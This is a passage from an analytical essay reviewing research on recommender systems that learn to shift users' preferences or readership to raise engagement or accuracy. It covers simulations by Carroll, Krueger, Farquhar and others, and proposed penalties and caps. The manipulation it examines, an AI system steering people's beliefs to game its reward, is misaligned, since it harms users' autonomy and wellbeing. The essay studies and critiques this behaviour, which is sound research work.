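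Preferences then change by a rule adapted from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait they call mindset flexibility sets how much weight a person gives to the current worldview relative to the one under consideration. The paper's online appendix covers a case with two options. The person imagines taking the option that a new worldview would favour, and values it partly by that worldview and partly by the current one. The best worldview to adopt is one of the two extremes, depending on where the person starts, so people in this model can polarize without a recommender.

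Carroll and colleagues add a feed to this. Their users expect future slates to exaggerate the mix of items in the last one, with each kind's share cubed to give extra weight to the most common kinds. The users then tend to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed enjoyable, with a weight of 0.9 on enjoyment under their current preferences and 0.1 on enjoyment under the new ones. A feed full of one kind of item therefore shifts the user's preferences toward that kind.

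All users start with preferences near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and each interaction lasts ten steps. Content is uniform around the circle, so no preference has more matching content than another. The recommender chooses among six slates, each with items spread in a bell shape around a central direction, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. Carroll and colleagues trained both the myopic recommender (γ = 0) and the long-horizon one (γ = 0.99) with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a neural network in small steps toward actions that yielded more reward than expected. Over ten steps, a γ of 0.99 hardly discounts later rewards, since the last step counts 91% as much as the first.

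### Where the coupling is

Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preferences, with a low peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a high peak of 4 at 270 degrees. They did this to highlight the incentive to make users more predictable, and they had likewise chosen a setup in which the system "would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences".

To see what β does to engagement, take a slate in which half the items match the user's preferences perfectly and half point the opposite way. The user picks a matching item with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which yields 1, and otherwise picks an opposite item, which yields −1. Expected engagement is

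(e^β − e^−β) / (e^β + e^−β) = tanh(β)

This is about 0.76 at β = 1 and 1.00 at β = 4. The slate suits both users equally well, and the value is lower at β = 1 only because that user picks the wrong item 12% of the time.

A slate of only perfect matches would yield an engagement of 1 at any β, because nobody can choose badly from it. Randomness lowers engagement only if the slate contains poor matches, and about a third of the items in each of the six slates lie more than 60 degrees from its centre. The coupling therefore comes from combining a varying β with a recommender that can match users' preferences only roughly. The table shows expected engagement per step for four kinds of slate. The figures follow from the choice rule, and Carroll and colleagues do not report them.

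| Slate | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect matches only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half matching, half opposite | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Centred on the user, 60-degree spread | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Uniform around the circle | 0.45 | 0.86 |

A user with β = 4 gets more from a completely random feed than a user with β = 1 gets from a slate targeted at them. Under these reward assumptions, someone running a recommender would much prefer users with β = 4.

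Low randomness also makes the choices of a user near 270 degrees reveal more about that user's preferences, so the recommender can work out sooner what to show. The simulation therefore contains both possible links between predictability and engagement, because some users' preferences are easier to infer and some users get more out of a feed that matches their preferences. The first link probably matters less here, because Carroll and colleagues sped up training by giving the recommender statistical estimates of each user's preferences as an input.

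One could also read β as strength of preference. In the choice rule, β and the length of the preference arrow affect behaviour only through their product, so a user with four times the β chooses exactly like a user whose preferences are four times as strong. On this reading, the simulation assumes that people with preferences near 270 degrees care more about what they watch. People with certain real preferences may care more, but 270 degrees doesn't represent any particular real preference.

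### What the recommenders did

The long-horizon recommender concentrated users' preferences around 270 degrees, about 140 degrees from where they began. The myopic recommender shifted them in the same direction, but much less. With a random feed, most users drifted the other way, toward the lower peak at 80 degrees.

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's items by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the preferences they would have had after a random feed. The table gives total scores per interaction, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions. The two penalized recommenders also earned reward for the second and third scores.

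| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest on the ordinary measure of engagement, with 7.49 against 5.71 for the myopic one. The items its users picked scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences. Items drawn at random from the circle would score zero on average, so the picked items matched those initial preferences no better than random ones.

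The comparison between the first two columns is better controlled than anything in the user-tampering experiment, because only the discount factor differs. It is good evidence that the long-horizon recommender was steering and that steering raised its score. The size of that effect is less clear, because the penalized myopic recommender scored 6.20, about half a point more than the ordinary myopic one, without planning ahead. At least part of the 1.78 gap was therefore available to a recommender that didn't steer. The standard errors, all below 0.1, describe variation between simulated interactions, not between training runs, so retraining might give a somewhat different gap.

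### The same users with equal randomness

If β were 1 for everyone, rotating a user and a slate together through any angle would change nothing, because the choice rule, the engagement and the preference update depend only on relative angles. With slates available in every direction, the best attainable engagement would be the same for all preferences. By the equal-engagement result, a recommender that could observe those preferences would gain nothing by steering. One that had to estimate them might still gain a little by bringing them together in a known region, but these users' preferences start close together anyway.

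The six slates break the symmetry slightly. At β = 1, a user in line with a slate yields about 0.74 per step, while a user midway between two slates that are 60 degrees apart yields about 0.70. Shifting the second user 30 degrees into line with a slate therefore adds at most 0.04 per step, or 0.4 over the whole interaction. (The slate centres that Carroll and colleagues list are not quite evenly spaced, so the true figure may be a little higher.) A long-horizon recommender might nudge users toward the nearest slate for this gain, but it would have no reason to move them 140 degrees around the circle.

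Users' preferences would still drift. Users who see a slate with a spread of 60 degrees expect a feed with a spread of only about 35 degrees, and they would adjust their preferences to enjoy it. If the nearest slate to 130 degrees were centred at 120, a recommender that showed it at every step would shift their preferences toward 120. On a plot, the preferences would gather in one place, much as in the original experiment, but nearer to where they started.

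Making β constant would also alter how users' preferences change under a random feed. A random feed contains every direction equally, and the users' starting preferences are symmetric around 130 degrees, so only β could make them drift in one direction rather than the other. They do drift, toward 80 degrees, so β must affect the preference updates as well as the engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the two peaks attractor points because users who look for convenient preferences find them where they would choose well.

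A constant β is therefore an imperfect way to decouple the simulation, because it also changes the preference dynamics. A cleaner way would be to keep the original β and divide the recommender's reward at each step by the highest engagement attainable for the user's current preferences. Users would respond to every slate as before and still be drawn to the same two peaks, but the maximum reward at each step would be 1, which a recommender would earn by matching the user's current preferences.

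Carroll and colleagues report neither experiment, and nobody appears to have published either since. The prediction that large-scale steering would disappear therefore rests only on the symmetry argument. That argument is strong for an ideal recommender, but a trained one might still deviate from the optimal policy, because choosing a slightly worse slate would reduce its reward only a little.

### When influence is optimal

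Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave a general condition under which a system gets more reward by changing the person it serves. Their system is rewarded according to the person's state of mind at each moment, and they argue that this is roughly true of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement. Their theorem covers a simple deterministic case in which the person has two possible states of mind and the system can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

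When only the state of mind varies, those two averages are the best attainable engagement in each state, and the theorem's condition is the same as coupling in favour of the second state. The theorem does not cover the case where the averages are equal, which the equal-engagement result addresses.

Their main example illustrates the condition. An assistant can leave a user called Bob alone, which earns 10 per step, or show him conspiracy theories. The first time it shows him one, Bob hates it and the reward is −100. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns 100. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 20 and converting him earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. The example is heavily coupled, since a converted Bob yields ten times as much reward per step as the original. If each later showing earned 10, converting him would earn 110 less than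 leaving him alone at any horizon.

Carroll and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as weak, and they are in the sense that two states of mind would be exactly equal only by coincidence, so a system will nearly always have some difference to exploit. But the required horizon depends on the size of that difference, which is most of the practical question, and the theorem specifies neither. If a converted Bob were worth 10.1 per step, the assistant would need 1,100 further steps to recover the initial loss of 110.

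An example in their appendix isolates the effect of coupling even better. In one state of mind, a person assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. In the other, which the influence produces, the same person assigns 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. The person prefers inaction by 5 in both states. Yet a system that adds up rewards will influence the person at every step except the last, since it gets 20 per step by doing so and 5 by holding back. Subtracting 20 from both rewards in the second state removes the incentive without changing the person's preferences between the two actions. It is debatable whether such numbers can be compared across states of mind when they measure wellbeing, but a system trained on engagement compares them anyway, because it adds up everyone's clicks in the same unit.

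Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly than we need for studying steering. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. They explicitly include side effects. By this definition, the simulation with constant β would probably still contain an incentive for influence, since matching keeps users near the slates it shows them, while a random feed would let them spread out. The definition is reasonable for someone who wants to protect users from any influence, but meeting it doesn't show that a recommender earns more by having changed them.

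They also show that a longer horizon can either encourage or discourage steering users. It gives a system time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone, as with Bob, but it can also make the system account for later losses that a myopic one ignores. In their example, clickbait yields the most reward at the first step but then leaves users disillusioned, so a long-horizon recommender avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

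It is also not always obvious which systems are myopic. A recommender may choose each video by predicting how long the whole session will last if it shows that video. If engineers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, each round improves on the last, and with accurate enough predictions it converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. The recommender with a discount factor of 0 in the 2022 simulation represents systems that predict only the immediate response.

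*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) contains a similar result about populations instead of preferences. On a platform where content providers come and go, the myopic policy, which serves present users best, is also optimal in the long run if growth in the number of providers has the same linear effect for every group. If the effect differs between groups, the myopic policy can fall short, because building up one group at the expense of another may give better long-run results. It can also fall short when the effects are equal but level off as a group grows.

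### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

The 2022 paper mainly proposes a way to forecast, before deployment, how a recommender will change its users, and to train recommenders that change them less. Much of this proposal does not depend on the coupling.

The forecasting method uses records of what older recommenders showed and what users chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 such records from simulated users. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and the choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. If the predictions are good, the preference estimates should be good too. The network can then be used to simulate how a user's preferences would change in response to slates from a new recommender. Its estimates of current preferences were nearly as accurate as those from an exact calculation that used the true preference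 dynamics.

None of that requires some preferences to yield more engagement than others, but it does require the modeller to know the choice rule, including β, which nobody knows for real users. Carroll and colleagues found that assuming the wrong β made predictions of choices on fresh data worse, and they suggest using such prediction errors to refine the choice rule. Comparing predictions could also test the coupling. If a model in which β varies with preferences predicted real choices no better than one with a constant β, this source of coupling would have little support.

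The network's estimates were less reliable for the long-horizon recommender, which steered users. It estimated that this recommender would earn 5.58, but the true figure was 7.49. It also estimated that the recommended items would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but they scored −0.08. The network therefore understated both the gain and the harm from steering, though it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. It may have understated them because few users in the older records had moved as far as this recommender took them.

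The penalty compares the engagement that items get under the user's current preferences with what the same items would have got under some reference preferences. Let r be the first quantity, r₀ the engagement under initial preferences, and r₁ the engagement under the preferences a random feed would have produced. The penalized reward is

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r₁)

where ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set the strength of the two penalties. With both at one third, this is a third of r + r₀ + r₁, so the recommender is in effect maximizing the sum of the three scores in the results table. Carroll and colleagues gave the scores equal weight in this way.

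For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and the score by random-feed preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left it below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. That is a large drop for a company that depends on engagement, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The penalized recommender's items also suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so to some extent it was serving preferences users no longer had.

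The size of this improvement depends on the coupling. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender scored so badly by initial preferences because moving users to the other side of the circle increased its reward. Without the coupling, it would behave more like a matching recommender, and the penalty would have less to correct. In the myopic columns, the penalty raised the score by initial preferences from 1.99 to 3.61, which gives a rough idea of how much less. The penalty would still flag drift in a decoupled simulation, because it compares items with reference preferences regardless of whether the change increased the recommender's reward.

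Such a penalty can also create its own incentives. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted in 2024 from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judges everything by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences in the process. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition and never written. The influence does not depend in either case on his being more rewarding to serve as an unhappy poet.

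*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping preference shifts instead of penalizing them. The system may move a person's preferences only so far from the path they would have taken under a baseline policy, with one cap on each step and another on the total. These caps apply to the preferences themselves, whereas the 2022 penalty applies to how well particular items suit them. Using a cap instead of a penalty matters most when the coupling is strong, because a recommender under a penalty can still accept a large shift if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. A cap rules out such a shift regardless of how much engagement it would add.

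## A news recommender that gains by changing who its users are

Users in the last two simulations could not leave. Real readers can stop visiting a site, and a recommender's results may improve when certain readers do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news site whose readers returned more or less often depending on what it showed them. They scored the site's recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks, so it could raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict.

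The second route is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. The shift can be covariate shift, which changes who the users are, or concept shift, which changes what a given user clicks on. The preference changes in the earlier simulations were all concept shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that neither kind is bad in itself. For example, a collision-warning system causes a desirable change in its own data whenever a driver brakes in time.

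They also separate three things that people tend to confuse when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. The first term covers whether the recommender gains from a shift, and the other two cover whether it learns to seek that gain. They write that a recommender on a news site stands to gain from losing readers whenever some types of reader are harder to predict than the rest. This is coupling, with best attainable accuracy in place of best attainable engagement.

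### A worse prediction that pays off one step later

Before simulating news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal such incentives.

In the first, the learner receives no inputs and repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² in one hidden state and zero in the other. Since the loss is squared error, the best prediction for the current step is always zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will be exactly zero.

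If the learner predicts a for y₂, its expected squared error on that number is

E[(y₂ − a)²] = 1 + a²

A prediction just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the loss now, but at the next step it removes the variance of y₁, which would have added σ². This lowers the total loss when σ² is above 0.25, or when γσ² is above 0.25 if the learner discounts future losses. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts just over 0.5 has an average loss of 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for one that always predicts zero.

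We can decouple this test by giving y₁ the same variance in both states. The high prediction would still switch the state and lose 0.25, but it would gain nothing.

Ordinary gradient descent passes the test, even though the incentive is present. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which doesn't depend on what happens to y₁ at the next step, so it pulls the second prediction back toward zero.

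The result changes with population-based training, a method for tuning neural networks while they train, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). Many learners train in parallel. After every interval of T steps, the method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies whole learners, including their current predictions, it can select directly for behavior that gradient descent would never reinforce. Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. When σ² is large enough, a learner that has been predicting above 0.5 tends to have a low loss at that step, so the method copies it.

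Large populations often failed the test. As Krueger and colleagues had expected, failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals, which give selection more chances to act.

### Playing against one's own last move

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent's move is the learner's own previous move. The rewards are:

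| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The highest possible reward is 0.5 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, so this environment is strongly coupled. A learner with a discount factor above 0.5 should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so their learners should have defected.

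Learners trained by REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, defected. When population-based training was added with a large population, they often cooperated. This happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon can't fully explain it. Selection also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and is now receiving the reward for that. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defection. It earns 0.5 for one step, and selection copies it. The copy also earns 0.5 for one step. After that, both play against their own earlier defections and earn −0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces them with cooperators.

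To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized the summed reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0 and no outer layer, and 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. A learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperation can end up with the higher estimated value. The result is somewhat fragile, since it needed a favourable starting state and one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without them the learner always defected. Even so, setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that a trained recommender behaves myopically.

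Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, which worsens its own ranking. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

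Few news sites train recommenders in populations, but many do something similar by hand. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the loss of a newly deployed model into two parts:

loss after deployment = loss on present users + (loss on the users it produces − loss on present users)

Training on past data reduces only the first part of the sum. A company that picks its model by A/B testing selects on the whole sum, so it may prefer a model that makes people more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the company gains little this way if it has little power to change how its users behave. Coupling separately limits the gain, because even a company with great power over its users gains little if the changed users are no easier to predict.

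The comparison with population-based training holds only if each version keeps the same users long enough for changes in those users to affect its score. If a company reassigned users to versions every morning, it would be doing something close to context swapping.

### Ten types of reader

The news environment has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty and ten interests, one for each article type, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. One reader arrives at each step, and the chance that the reader belongs to a given type is proportional to e raised to that type's loyalty. The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It takes the reader's type as input and chooses an article type for the top position. The reader then clicks on an article, with probability proportional to e raised to the reader's interest in its type, and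 the network trains on that click.

Each visit changes the reader's type in two ways:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

new interest in the top article = old interest + 0.003, then rescale all ten interests

An interest can be negative, so a bad recommendation can reduce loyalty. Interest in whatever the recommender puts on top always rises. Krueger and colleagues based this rise on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

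At these rates, the mix of reader types can change much faster than each type's interests. Suppose a reader type has an interest of 0.9 in its favourite topic and gets that topic on a hundred visits. Even if the interest stayed at 0.9, the type's loyalty would rise by 2.7, and the type would become about 15 times as common relative to one whose loyalty hadn't changed. The same hundred recommendations can turn a type's interests by at most about 17 degrees.

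In each trial, twenty recommenders each served their own copy of this readership. All copies started with the same readers, whose loyalties were nearly equal. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. The training copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps and tuned no other settings. They measured the change in interests by the cosine distance between each reader type's initial and current interests. They measured the change in readership by the KL divergence between the initial and current mix of types, which is zero when the two are identical.

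With population-based training, accuracy and both kinds of shift rose faster, and readers' interests ended up further from where they started. The readership typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training when accuracy was low, and more only when it was above 60%. The overall pattern held as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

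Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning without population-based training and made no clear difference to the shift with it. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the readerships in different copies diverge, so what a recommender learned in one copy may be wrong for the readers in another.

### Who gains loyalty

The coupling here arises because a reader with one dominant interest is easier to predict than one who likes everything equally. Under the published equations, the best possible guess is right 10% of the time for an evenly interested reader and at most about 24% of the time for any reader. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless report accuracies above 60%. Their simulation presumably made clicks follow interests more closely than the printed formula does, so we cannot calculate from the paper how much more predictable some simulated readers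 were than others.

Under the loyalty rule, predictable readers become loyal faster if the recommender serves them well, an effect missing from the earlier simulations. A reader type with an interest of 0.9 in one topic gains 0.027 in loyalty each time it gets that topic, while an evenly interested type gains only about 0.009, whatever it sees. A recommender that only predicts the next click will therefore accumulate predictable readers without sacrificing anything. Much of the collapse to a single type may be a side effect of good predictions.

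The simulation also doesn't penalize the recommender for losing readers, because exactly one reader arrives at every step. When one type stays away, another takes its place. On a real site, readers who leave might not be replaced. Suppose a site has 100 readers whose clicks it predicts correctly 70% of the time and 100 whose clicks it predicts correctly 30% of the time. If the second group leaves, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but the number of correct predictions per round falls from 100 to 70, so a recommender judged on its average gains while one judged on its total loses.

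Real companies mostly care about totals. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says the teams that run recommenders typically optimize for purchases, subscriptions or retention. Those teams are a kind of outer loop around mostly myopic algorithms. A team that selects for retention would tend to reject a version of the recommender that drove many people away, but it might still favour one that made the remaining users more profitable.

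### What "by construction" concedes

Krueger and colleagues emphasize that shift takes place in the news environment "by construction" and say that they designed their environments to include incentives for it. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal an incentive that had been hidden.

Answering that question requires an environment in which the incentive exists. If y₁ had equal variance in both states, every sensible algorithm would pass the first unit test, so passing it would be uninformative. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma with the reward for past cooperation removed. So the objection that weakened Kasirzadeh and Evans's conclusions has little force against the unit tests. They support the claim that when a long-term incentive exists, population-based training can make a learner act on it even if the learner's inner training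 ignores it. They don't show how often real recommenders face such an incentive, and the claim would be true even if none did.

The news results are weaker evidence, even for the conditional claim. A recommender that learns faster will show readers their favourite topics sooner, so their loyalty and interests will shift faster whether or not selection favours the shift. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy was meant to control for this, but the comparison averages over all time steps. A recommender that passes 60% accuracy early spends longer above it, and its readers keep changing during that time. Accuracy also depends partly on the shift, since readers with narrower interests are easier to predict.

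A run that separated accuracy from reader type would have helped. It could give all ten reader types the same ten interest strengths, each in a different order, and adjust the interests after each update so that the favourite topic always kept the same share of clicks. Readers could still come, go and change favourites, but a fully trained recommender would be equally accurate with any of them. If population-based training still produced faster shifts, faster learning would be the likely cause.

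I would not expect the incentive to vanish completely, because these recommenders learn as they go. A hundred visits provide about ten examples of each reader type when ten types arrive equally often, but a hundred examples of a single type when only that one is left. Selection would still favour recommenders whose readership had narrowed early, even though no type was inherently easier to predict. That advantage should fade as the recommender learns about all the types.

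### Changing what the recommender gets credit for

Decoupling alters the simulated users to test whether the recommender had anything to gain from steering them. A designer who already believes it did cannot alter real users, and has to change the learner instead.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove a system's incentive to control "delicate" parts of its surroundings. A part is delicate if, like political beliefs, it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. The designer calculates the reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. The system still earns credit for the effects of its actions, except those that work through the delicate part. This removes the instrumental control incentive over that part, because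 no path leads from the action through it to the reward.

Their simplest example involves an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent has to push them into a river to get through. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues' agent values the short way at zero, as if the person were still blocking it after the push, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, but it has no reason to cause or prevent the fall.

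This example doesn't change the coupling. A person in the river is still worth 9 more than a person on the path, but the agent ignores the difference when deciding whether to push.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a modified version of the news environment. Their recommender earns 1 when the reader clicks on the recommended article and 0 otherwise, so its reward depends on how much readers like their favourite topic. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender influence loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that population-based training used for selection. One variant scored recommenders as if readers still had their initial interests. Another used the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and a third assumed that each reader's favourite topic became slightly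 more popular at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three variants reduced the change in readers' interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation variant reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty shifted as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced the change in interests at first but increased it later, because it improved accuracy and so led the recommender to show readers the same topics more often.

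This comparison tests Krueger and colleagues' hypothesis better than their own news experiment does. Both versions use population-based training and reach similar accuracy, but selection gives credit for changed interests in only one. The smaller shift without that credit suggests that selection had been favouring recommenders partly for changing their readers' interests. But some of the reduction may have another cause, because scoring by initial interests also favours recommenders that keep serving those interests.

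The readers' interests still changed. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, because the simulation makes readers like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shifts them more because it shows the same topics repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They also acknowledge that this simulation does not meet that condition.

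### The price of ignoring influence, and the gaps

Giving up credit for influence can greatly reduce reward when the coupling is strong. In the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a commenter imagines a site that suggests five posts in a row to a reader who leaves after the first one they don't click. The reader clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. A first panda post gets a click with probability only 0.4, but anyone who clicks becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts yield about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts yield 2, because a converted reader both clicks more often and stays longer. A recommender that ignores its influence on opinions predicts that every panda post will do as badly as the first, so it shows cats and gets about half as many clicks.

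The same commenter notes that if every available post changes the reader's mind, it will change whichever post the recommender chooses. A designer may also leave the incentive in place by accident. For example, Everitt and colleagues' remedy depends on a model that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that designers would normally fit such a model to past clicks, which already reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people became easier to influence, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender trained on it. Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence, even though the diagram shows no path through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Showing each user in the training data only one post would avoid the problem but would lose most of the data.

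In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and found that each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case that their own method would miss, in which the content that most interests someone with a particular worldview would also radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to change this person would still show them the content because it is the best match. Making all users equally profitable would not prevent this, because the content would still be the best match.

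## Opinion models in which extreme users click more

A recommender can push people toward extremes just by showing them the best match at every step. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019; journal version 2021) presents a small model of this process. Although the recommender never plans ahead, its users become more extreme and click more as they do. The extra clicks follow directly from the formula that determines when a user clicks, though later papers cite them as a finding.

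### A reader and two kinds of article

The reader has an opinion o between −1 and 1 on a single issue, such as immigration. Every article takes one of two positions, p = −1 or p = +1. After each recommendation, the reader's opinion becomes a weighted average:

new opinion = α × prejudice + β × current opinion + γ × p

The three weights add up to 1. The prejudice is the reader's initial opinion, which keeps pulling on all later ones. Seeing the headline is enough to change the opinion, whether or not the reader clicks. The probability of a click is

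1/2 + (o × p)/2

so a reader at 0.6 clicks on +1 articles with probability 0.8 and on −1 articles with probability 0.2.

The recommender first shows one article of each kind. It then tracks how often the reader has clicked on each kind, and shows the more successful kind with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. Rossi and colleagues mostly set ε to 0.05. This type of rule, known as epsilon-greedy, cannot steer, so any change in opinions in this model is drift.

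### Two possible outcomes for the same reader

Rossi and colleagues found that nearly every simulation settled into showing mostly +1 articles or mostly −1 articles. They derived the average opinion in the long run for each case:

(α × prejudice ± γ × (1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

Their main example uses weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, and a prejudice of 0.30. If +1 articles dominate, the formula gives an opinion of 0.60, and the reader then clicks on 77% of recommendations. If −1 articles dominate, it gives an opinion of −0.30, and the reader clicks on 63.5%. With articles chosen at random, the opinion would average 0.15 and the reader would click on half of them.

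A recommender seeking clicks can end up showing −1 articles to a reader who started at 0.30, because it has very few clicks to go on at first and two −1 articles in a row are enough to move this reader to −0.03. After that, −1 articles are the better choice, and each one shown increases their advantage. With these weights, either outcome is possible for any prejudice between −0.9 and 0.9. If the prejudice has twice the weight of the articles, the range shrinks to between −0.45 and 0.45, and simulations with 1,000 runs for each of 21 prejudices closely matched that prediction.

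Most of the simulated readers ended up with opinions more extreme than their prejudices. Rossi and colleagues observed that recommendations were more effective when opinions were more extreme. They simulated a reader with no prejudice either way under 116 combinations of weights. The average click rate rose from 0.5 when articles had no influence on the reader to 0.9 when the prejudice had no influence.

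### Why extremity pays

The recommender can always choose an article on the reader's side, so the best attainable click rate is

c(o) = (1 + |o|)/2

This is 0.5 for a neutral reader and 1 for a reader at either extreme. The model is therefore coupled by construction, and simulating it could not have shown otherwise.

The coupling comes from the click rule, under which each reader's click rates on the two kinds of article add up to 1. A reader who becomes keener on one side must become less keen on the other by the same amount, and a neutral reader clicks on only half of the articles of each kind. The site has no centrist articles for Russell's die-hard centrist to read, and the rule excludes undecided voters who eagerly read both sides.

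Although the model is coupled, a recommender that could see the reader's opinion would usually gain nothing by planning. If the reader starts with a positive opinion, a +1 article is most likely to be clicked now, and it also moves the opinion further from zero than a −1 article would. Showing only +1 articles takes the opinion at least as far from zero as any other sequence could, so matching each article to the reader's opinion collects as many clicks as any plan could.

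The exception is a reader who has already ended up on the wrong side. Suppose the reader from the main example has seen only −1 articles for a long time and has settled at −0.35, with a click rate of 0.675. Switching to +1 articles would cut the click rate to 0.325 at first, but the rate would then climb toward 0.825. After 11 articles, the extra clicks would make up for the early loss. A long-horizon recommender would therefore make the switch, which would steer the reader. The epsilon-greedy rule could make the same switch only by luck.

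### The same reader with a flat click rate

In a decoupled version of the model, the reader clicks on articles they agree with with probability 0.75 and on articles they disagree with with probability 0.25, however strong their opinion. (A reader whose opinion is exactly zero can count as agreeing with both kinds.) The rule for updating opinions is unchanged.

If a reader has weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and a prejudice of 0.2, and sees only +1 articles, their opinion approaches (0.02 + 0.1)/0.2 = 0.6 under either click rule.

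| +1 articles seen | Opinion | Click rate, original rule | Click rate, decoupled rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
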